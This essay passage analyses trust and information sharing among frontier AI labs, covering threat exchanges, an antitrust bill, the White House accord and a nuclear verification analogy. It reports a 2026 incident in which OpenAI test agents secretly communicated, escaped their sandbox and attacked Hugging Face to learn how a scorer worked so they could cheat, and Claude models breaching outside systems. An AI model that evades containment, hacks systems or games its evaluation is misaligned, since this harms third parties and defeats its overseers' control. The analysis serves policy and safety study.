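Jailbreaks are probably the easiest of these to share, since a company can fix its own model before telling the others. A warning about a new capability is riskier to share because it could reveal to competitors how good an unreleased model is. Members would show considerable trust if they regularly exchanged such warnings before release.

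### What happens to a warning

Suppose a safety researcher at Google finds wording that gets Gemini to help with a biological weapon, and suspects it would work on other companies' models. Google can keep this to itself, because sharing is voluntary. If it decides to share, somebody has to confirm the finding fits one of the three categories. The Forum has not disclosed who does this or who may submit a warning. It says it brings together the teams building technical defences, so Google's researcher would probably deal with people in similar jobs at the other companies, and rarely with executives.

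Google would also want to remove anything commercially sensitive. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has published no list of what a sender must delete. Google might leave out the details of its safety filters and any mention of future products. But it would have to keep the exact wording, because the other companies need it to check whether their own models have the same flaw.

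Under the 2025 agreement, only member companies can receive the warning. The Forum has not disclosed whether all of them see every warning or whether Google could choose the recipients. If Google could send it to Microsoft alone, the exchange would not be evidence that Google trusted OpenAI.

Recipients may use the warning only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted areas of use, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attacks and safety research. OpenAI could therefore turn Google's discovery into a new test or training examples that teach its own model to refuse, but could not use it to make ChatGPT more capable in general.

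This restriction is easier to apply to files than to knowledge, because an engineer who learns how Gemini fails will still know it after moving to a product team. The Forum has not said whether anyone audits the recipients or what happens to a company that breaks the rules, so outsiders cannot tell how much members rely on enforcement rather than trust.

### What members have shared so far

Members have exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. In May it reported that the exchange had led to "concrete safety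 and security improvements across member firms".

The Forum has not published how many warnings companies have shared, who sent them, how quickly they arrived, or any example of a flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they hardly apply to a yearly total. For now, all the evidence that the exchange works comes from the Forum itself, which runs the exchange with its members' funding.

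The agreement has at least lasted. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that all six members were party to it (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore both stayed in despite their quarrel over access to Claude in August 2025. But membership requires little if a company can stay in without sharing any information, and leaving would attract bad publicity.

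Nobody seems to have measured whether members trust each other more than they did in 2025. In its May brief, the Forum describes information sharing as "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that it quickly loses value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. This treats trust mainly as a condition for sharing and leaves open whether sharing also builds trust. A change in what members share would be an indirect measure. If they first shared jailbreaks they had already fixed and later warned each other about unreleased capabilities, increased trust would be a likely explanation. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category of information without revealing any company's secrets.

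### The exchange on Chinese distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to help each other detect Chinese competitors copying their models through distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) called the collaboration "unusual".

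Sharing could help because each laboratory sees only the requests sent to its own models. A company copying models may send millions of requests, and could spread them over many accounts and several American providers. If Anthropic found a suspicious group of accounts, it could tell OpenAI and Google what to look for. The three companies have not disclosed what they exchange.

Distillation threatens the companies' income, but Meserole argued that it is also a safety problem, because a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole also told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allowed them to share, particularly about distillation. So two months after Bloomberg's report, the companies' lawyers may still have been unsure how much information they could exchange.

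### Whether a common opponent builds trust

The three laboratories would have good reason to cooperate against copying even if they did not trust each other. A company that would exploit its partners still loses money when someone else copies its model. Suppose, in the earlier numerical example, that a trustworthy laboratory would join an exchange of threat information 90% of the time and an exploitative one 80% of the time. Seeing a rival join would then raise the estimated probability that it is trustworthy from 50% to only about 53%.

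The cooperation could also end when the companies' interests change, for instance if one laboratory finds a technical defence against copying and no longer needs the others. Sherif's camp studies offer only limited encouragement. At a 1949 camp, uniting the boys against an outside team reduced hostility between the groups, but Sherif set the method aside because its effect was temporary and it widened the conflict.

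The exchange may still produce some evidence of whether a laboratory can be trusted. Explaining how to detect distillation also reveals how to avoid detection, and American laboratories could copy each other's models too. A partner that learned Anthropic's detection methods and never used that knowledge against Anthropic would deserve more trust, but Anthropic might not notice if the partner did.

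A warning that helps only the recipient would be more informative about trust between laboratories than one that also helps the sender. If OpenAI found an attack that worked on Claude but not on its own models, reporting it would strengthen a competitor and bring OpenAI no direct benefit. The Forum's agreement allows such warnings, but nobody outside the Forum knows whether members send them.

Cooperation against Chinese companies may also reduce trust between American and Chinese laboratories. Senator Jim Banks said that "Communist China is working every day to steal our technology" when he announced the proposed law discussed below. A Chinese laboratory that hears this might reasonably suspect that an American proposal for joint safety tests or a slowdown was another way to hold it back. If the accusations of copying are accurate, the Americans are right to keep their detection methods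 from the companies they suspect. But copying is a weaker reason to withhold a warning that a Chinese model can be tricked into helping with a biological weapon, because such a flaw endangers Americans as well.

American companies outside the Forum miss its warnings too, so an attacker who finds six companies prepared can try another. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to test sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of leading models, and in May it was still working on this. Including non-members early would be worthwhile. In Scacco and Warren's experiment in Nigeria, men who took a course with only members of their own religion discriminated more than men who took no course. Six companies are very different from the men in those classes, but the result is a reason to be wary of closed groups.

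### Receiving warnings without sending any

A Forum member can free-ride by reading everyone else's warnings while keeping its own discoveries private. The Mercatus Center describes the underlying problem, which is common in research, in its discussion of AI collaboration. Companies usually cannot capture the full value to society of what they discover, so they have too little reason to fund the work.

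Suppose each of the six members has one warning to share. The sender gives up 2 units to prepare it, in staff time, legal review and lost advantage, and each of the other five members gains 1 unit from it. If everyone shares, each company gains 5 units and gives up 2, for a net gain of 3. A company that withholds its warning while the others share has a net gain of 5. If nobody shares, nobody gains anything.

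More trust would not solve this problem, because a company that cares only about its own payoff does best by withholding even if it is certain that all the others will share. This differs from the earlier example of two laboratories deciding whether to share a sensitive finding, where a well-meaning laboratory wanted to share once it was confident that its partner would. A company needs a reason other than trust to contribute, such as concern for public safety or fear of losing access.

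Repeated exchanges can create that fear. Suppose the others cut off a free-rider for good after one round. The free-rider gets 5 and then nothing, while a company that keeps sharing gets 3 in every round. If *q* is the probability that the exchange continues after each round, sharing yields an expected total of 3/(1 − *q*), which is at least 5 when *q* is 40% or more. But a company that sends nothing may have found nothing, so the others might take longer to become suspicious. If a company could free-ride for four rounds before losing access, sharing would do at least as well only if *q*<sup>4</sup> were at least 0.4, which requires a *q* of at least about 80%.

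Free-riding is therefore less tempting when members can see who contributes and expect the arrangement to last. The Forum has not published a minimum contribution. It says a narrow scope helps sustain participation, which is plausible because engineers are more likely to contribute to an exchange that gives them information they need. The Forum could also tell members how many warnings each has sent, but a simple count would reward companies for sending trivial ones, and Meserole has urged information-sharing schemes to favour useful signals over volume. It would be better to ask recipients whether each warning led them to change anything.

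### Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

Antitrust law is a problem for the Forum because competitors can use an exchange of information to coordinate their business. For example, a warning that a rival's next model has dangerous abilities may also reveal its planned release date. In December 2024, American regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to the American Action Forum, the regulators opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026 and meanwhile told companies to consult the statutes and case law.

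Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent a project even if a court would have allowed it. A March 2026 Lawfare analysis argued that the mere perception of a threat from enforcers can deter cautious companies. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the same analysis suggested that antitrust concerns may limit collaboration on unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their 2025 tests. That may be right, but both companies also had commercial reasons to keep those models to themselves. The Forum's members did sign an agreement under existing law, though it took them about a year.

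Senator Banks, a Republican, and Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 to remove some of this uncertainty. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance in good faith about defined security risks. These include theft or distillation by China and other listed countries, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing.

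A company that relied on either exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost exclusively for security. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses. The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information. Customers could still sue, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement that failed these tests or would probably increase the risks overall.

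Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) described the bill as "narrowly tailored". The description fits the permitted purposes, but the permitted conduct is broader. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a release from Schiff's office, mentions delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models, while the bill also covers agreements to limit development and training. The explicit ban on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information, so the most commercially significant agreements would have fewer explicit limits. A company would still have to show that an agreement to delay was for security.

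The release names the Forum as a channel the bill would cover. Google was the only Forum member among the endorsers listed in the release. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports the bill and argues that antitrust law should not deter legitimate work on AI security.

The exemption's status in the annual defence bill is unclear. Schiff and Banks submitted a version as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July, and it was left pending without a vote (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later they introduced the separate bill, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). On 15 September a Bloomberg article cited one unnamed person who said the measure had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense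 bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes that the exemption will be in the final text. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has become law.

The Banks and Schiff bill is modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Utilities, banks and other industries want Congress to use the defence bill to extend it through 2035.

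### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane disclosed the company's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said the three needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, reported that Lehane compared such coordination to airlines helping each other with safety. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

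Lehane's position is easier to defend for a jailbreak warning than for an agreement to slow down. Airlines can tell each other about a faulty part without agreeing to fly fewer planes. AI companies seem to have wanted legal protection for a slowdown, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate one.

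The timing is mildly encouraging. Lehane spoke three days after Amodei published the essay calling for restraint, and the talks had already lasted several weeks, so they cannot have been just a response to the publicity. OpenAI was also willing to proceed without waiting for Congress. But Lehane did not disclose who attended or what the companies had told each other, so it is unclear whether they took a risk in trusting each other or merely held meetings.

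### When trust becomes collusion

Trust between rivals can harm everyone else. Companies that secretly fix prices also need to trust each other, because each could profit by undercutting the rest. If the leading laboratories learned through safety meetings to rely on each other's promises, they could use that trust to delay cheaper products as well as dangerous ones.

Forum members could also harm smaller companies without intending to. Suppose Anthropic suspects a start-up of distillation and warns the other members, who all close its accounts. If Anthropic was wrong, an innocent start-up has lost access to most of the leading American models at once. A small developer outside the Forum may also receive security warnings late, and then lose customers because its model is less secure. According to Law360, the Trump administration used the phrase "moat-digging" to express a similar suspicion,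 that the large companies want an exemption to keep competitors out.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that safety exchanges require very little of the information a cartel would use. A company can describe a jailbreak without mentioning prices, customers or release dates. The Forum already limits both the subjects of its exchanges and how the information can be used. The bill would effectively penalize a company that strayed from security, because the company would lose the bill's protection. ProMarket also published an argument that guidance from regulators could help keep such collaboration good for competition.

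This reply is convincing for technical warnings, but less so for agreements to delay a model, because the delay is both the safety measure and the restriction on competition. Supervision under the bill would also have gaps, since companies would not have to notify anyone before exchanging information and their notices about delays would stay secret. A smaller competitor might therefore never learn of an agreement that affected it. A version that Representative Latta proposed in the House would at least have sent the notices to the Federal Trade Commission as well, according to the text published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

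Some modest rules would make the exchange safer for outsiders. The Forum could pass urgent warnings to affected non-members within a fixed time, and members could do their own investigation of a suspected customer before closing its account. An independent lawyer could attend meetings and stop any discussion of prices or release dates. Regulators could publish a summary of each agreed delay once the danger had passed. However, these rules would also make good behaviour weaker evidence of trust, since a company might be behaving well only because a lawyer is present.

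## The AI security incidents of 2026 and the companies' response

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI and the other members of the Forum had by then been exchanging warnings for more than a year. An emergency like this is a harder test of relations between laboratories than a planned exercise, because they can't spend a year negotiating what to share.

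OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat. No human had directed them to attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

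### The order of events

Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did. SC Media reported that Hugging Face's own AI system had detected the breach and that the company was already investigating when OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role in a notice published on 21 July and updated a week later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent leaving messages for others and reaching the internet against the rules |
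| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge do not know how extensively the agents are communicating |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, which connects the attack to the company's own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
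| 29 July to 16 August | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spend six days at OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents of its own |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

OpenAI acted quickly after tracing the attack to its own models. It notified Hugging Face, contributed to the company's review of the attack, and gave the company's security team special access to OpenAI's models for defence. It also told the supplier of a software package about flaws the agents had exploited, and began notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used.

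The slowest warning was inside OpenAI, where nearly two months passed between the first observation in late May and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to early signs, and has since introduced clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a test. More trust between laboratories would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI's leaders could not have told other laboratories about a danger they had not recognised.

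### Whether the rivals responded together

There is no sign that any rival laboratory helped OpenAI contain or investigate the attack. OpenAI said its outside helpers were the security company CrowdStrike, METR, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. It also worked closely with Hugging Face, the victim.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped it run the tests, for leaving the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories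 to do similar reviews.

By the end of September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The laboratories investigated their own models separately and, as far as outsiders can tell, learned of each other's problems from public announcements.

The companies may have been in contact privately. The Frontier Model Forum already had a channel for such warnings but has not disclosed whether members used it for this incident. In mid-September, Chris Lehane disclosed talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that had begun several weeks earlier. Given that timing, the attack may have prompted the talks, but none of the three companies has said it did.

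Even friendly rivals would have had trouble investigating together. The best evidence was the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of it, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. A competitor's engineers who read a thousand transcripts would probably have learned a good deal about how OpenAI trains its models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over the attack, and few companies in that position would want a competitor to read their internal records. CrowdStrike and METR, which don't compete with OpenAI, could do much of the same work.

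A simpler form of joint response might have helped, though. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. If the laboratories had agreed that any victim of an attack by AI agents could send them all technical traces of it, and that each would check its logs and reply within a day, OpenAI might have recognised its agents on 17 July. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its side, but the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there by 19 July.

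Such a procedure would depend on honest answers. A laboratory that admits responsibility invites lawsuits and bad publicity, and other laboratories cannot easily check a denial, though an outside evaluator with access to the logs could.

Publishing findings already achieves part of what a joint response would. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Any competitor can act on that finding without a special relationship with OpenAI. Some had reason to, since METR noted that agents from other companies had also set up unauthorised message boards.

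### What METR could examine

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of agent transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The visitors took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

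OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the report to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The report excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, how the behaviour had arisen, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well the company had investigated. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from the deletions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

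The investigators had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose agents had taken part in the attack. They never caught the model lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

METR also disclosed in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that relies on invitations faces a milder version of the problem that two laboratories face when they test each other.

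For a rival such as Anthropic, METR's report is good evidence of what OpenAI's agents did but contains little about OpenAI's management. On 29 September the New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attack. METR could hardly have discovered this, since it had only six days and OpenAI's investigation process was outside its remit, but an evaluator who had worked on site at OpenAI since the spring might have.

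### Amodei's argument and the embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei argued in September that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure. He said less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so every company developing frontier models should act as if this one had been its own. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power.

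Taken literally, the principle is demanding. OpenAI had paused one stage of training on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to security work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. A rival that acted as if the attack had been its own would have to consider doing the same, at similar expense. That would require much more than searching old test records, as Anthropic did in July.

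The argument was also generous to a competitor. Anthropic markets itself on safety and could have used the attack in its advertising, but Amodei included his own company among those with something to answer for. OpenAI's managers might reasonably think slightly better of him for it. However, Anthropic had by then admitted to several incidents, which made gloating risky, and Amodei was using the attack as one of two main reasons for a general slowdown, so a rival trying to exploit the attack might have written much the same essay.

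Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators was a greater concession. The evaluators are meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November, and proposed that legislation require them. Competitors will learn most from what the evaluators themselves publish.

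### Whether evaluators replace trust or make it possible

A rival has less need to trust Anthropic if someone inside the company will report a broken promise. The earlier numerical example can show how much less, if each laboratory's choice is now whether to keep an agreement to slow down. With the same payoffs, keeping it is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that the other laboratory keeps it is above two-thirds.

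Now suppose evaluators work inside the other laboratory. Let *c* be the probability that they report a breach early enough for the first laboratory to speed up again and get 2 instead of 0. Keeping the agreement then yields 4*p* + 2*c*(1 − *p*) on average, while breaking it still yields 2 + *p*. Keeping it is better when *p* is greater than (2 − 2*c*)/(3 − 2*c*).

| Chance that evaluators report a breach in time | Confidence needed in the other laboratory |
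|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 95% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

If evaluators caught every breach, the laboratories would not need to trust each other to enter this agreement. Less reliable evaluators would still help a great deal. For example, a laboratory that saw a 50% chance of its rival breaching the agreement would refuse it without evaluators, but would comfortably accept it if evaluators caught four in five breaches.

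Evaluators inside Anthropic make it safer for OpenAI to slow down, but they don't ease Anthropic's doubts about OpenAI until OpenAI admits evaluators too. By committing first, Anthropic gave its competitors some protection with no guarantee of anything in return. Kydd's theory recommends this kind of gesture, although Anthropic may also gain customers and recruits from it.

Evaluators might also help trust develop, because laboratories that would never have risked a first agreement could now try one. A serious objection is that a company that behaves well while outsiders are watching may behave differently once they leave, so a record of promises kept under observation is weak evidence of its character.

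The objection is weaker for conduct that no agreement covers. An evaluator who works in a company for a year sees how managers react to bad news, and whether they correct mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Joint engineering projects rarely give a competitor this evidence about executives. Evaluators could also dispel false rumours. Under an agreed slowdown, an evaluator could report within days that a rumoured training run did not exist, without revealing anything about real runs.

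In the first few years, evaluators would probably do more to replace trust than to create it, because laboratories will act on the reports long before they judge anyone's character. Either way, competitors have to see the findings. Under the terms METR accepted at OpenAI, the company could remove any non-public information. If a company could censor a report of its own breach, *c* would stay close to zero.

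Government reviews can have the same defect. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that the federal government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was confidential, and asked President Trump to publish it. If officials inspect OpenAI's next model in secret, Anthropic has to rely on OpenAI's account of the review.

### The White House accord

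On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Their signatories were Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

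- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings may matter more than the audits because they include SpaceXAI, which does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

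Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties, and Duball reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. A company that skipped its audit would risk only embarrassment, and only if the omission was discovered. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the job as done. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

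All six companies signed, but they learned very little about each other from it, because refusing the President on camera would have been awkward for a trustworthy company and an exploitative one. The accord is therefore close to the compelled task in the earlier example, which left belief unchanged. The companies' later conduct will be more informative because the accord has no penalties. A company that pays for a thorough audit when it could get away with a cursory one gives its rivals some reason to believe it.

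Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That description seems generous, because an auditor could satisfy the reported terms by visiting once a year, and those terms don't require anyone to show the findings to people outside the company.

Critics object to letting the industry police itself. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. On this view, trust between the laboratories would not solve the problem, because companies that trusted each other could still agree on standards that suited them and left everyone else at risk.

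OpenAI's experience supports the criticism. The accord's second layer relies on an internal team to warn of problems, and on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that warnings at OpenAI had been ignored. Trump answered that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. METR's visit suggests otherwise, since three researchers learned a great deal in six days, although they needed OpenAI's cooperation. The better defence of the accord is that Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so a voluntary agreement may have been the most anyone could get.

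### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI did respond together to a different problem two months later. On 5 December they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted the same text, except that each put its own name first. Sharing a text was closer cooperation than in 2025, when they published separate reports about each other on the same day.

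The joint statement followed a confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, but the joint statement later described this attack as unrelated. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to the newer encryption because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

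Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, supported the government's call that day. Nobody explained which systems were at risk. People online speculated that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

The companies issued the joint statement partly to ease alarm. After consulting officials about what to disclose and when, they agreed on the statement's timing and on how to describe the danger, which they said was not an immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption in several years, and they brought that forward to the first half of 2027. Both promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate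 research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, a position that suits both companies commercially.

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, noted that they had not revealed whether the flaws merely weakened the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption or broke it completely. The public also does not know whether the companies found the same weakness, or whether either has seen the other's work. Withholding the dates may protect information about how capable the models were at the time. It also prevents either company from claiming to have been first.

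While both companies kept quiet, each depended on the other's silence, though there is no evidence that either delayed an announcement for the other's sake. Either could have published first and taken the credit for a historic result, and if it had also revealed its method, it could have made the other's restraint pointless. OpenAI could have done this just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

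Waiting also gave other people time to find the weaknesses. Two laboratories had found such flaws separately, so a third might too. If the chance of this were 5% a month, it would be about 26% over six months (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>) and about 84% over three years. The 5% is only a guess, but it illustrates why secrecy is useful mainly for allowing time to replace the old encryption. If criminals had found a flaw first, both companies would have had to explain why they had kept quiet, but publishing the details early might have helped the same criminals exploit it.

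The government made this mutual restraint much easier. Both companies had reported their findings to it, and a company that abandoned the restraint would have angered officials whose goodwill it needed. A leak would also have had few suspects. These conditions gave the companies assurance more than trust. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the administration had its own reason to bring the companies together, which was to avoid a repeat of the previous week's confusion. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued a statement the same day reminding the companies of their promises in the White House accord.

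Two companies that deeply distrusted each other could have signed this statement, since it required neither to reveal its discovery to the other. It would be stronger evidence of trust if Anthropic or OpenAI had told the other about its finding before officials brought them together, because that would have given a competitor an early look at what an unreleased model could do. Neither company has disclosed whether that happened.

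## American and Soviet scientists measuring each other's nuclear tests in 1988

AI laboratories have been testing each other's models and exchanging warnings for less than two years, which is too short to tell whether any goodwill will last. American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories started from much deeper hostility, and their cooperation lasted more than 25 years. It began in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured the power of one of the other's nuclear explosions while trying not to reveal how its own weapons worked.

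### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not ratify it, but from 1976 both countries said they would respect its limit. Each then accused the other of cheating. Siegfried Hecker, who became director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1986, recalled that about 160 such complaints were on file in Geneva. His account appears in *Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table of American participants published in *Los Alamos Science* in 1996.

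Each country estimated the power, or yield, of the other's explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains why American estimates of Soviet tests were too high. The Americans had derived their formula largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an identical explosion there looks bigger. The Americans had seen the same error in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. From 1981 until 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely"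 violations.

Seismic estimates also had a random error of a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements would fall between half and double the true yield. President Reagan wanted to replace them with CORRTEX, which used a cable buried near the explosion and was supposed to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

| True yield (kilotons) | Likely readings with a factor of 2 | Likely readings with a factor of 1.3 |
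|---|---|---|
| 150 (at the limit) | 75 to 300 | 115 to 195 |
| 200 | 100 to 400 | 154 to 260 |
| 300 (double the limit) | 150 to 600 | 231 to 390 |

With either method, a country that tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it about half the time. The more accurate method makes the apparent excess smaller, and it can distinguish a legal test from one at double the limit. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that even with the less accurate method, a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both escaping notice was less than one in 1,600.

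A limit on the computing power used to train AI models would cause similar arguments, since an outsider's estimate of a rival's training run will also have a margin of error. The laboratories would need to agree beforehand how large an apparent breach must be to justify a complaint. The negotiators of 1974 tried to do this by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

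They had also agreed to exchange data on past explosions, which would have let each side correct its formula to account for the other's rock. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify while the measurements were so uncertain. The two countries therefore observed the limit for years without the data they needed to check each other's compliance. Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, calls this situation bizarre in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

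### The seismic stations of 1986

Scientists outside the American government reached the Soviet test site first. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American and Soviet scientists ran them together. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet weapon tests to record, but they could still collect data on the local rock.

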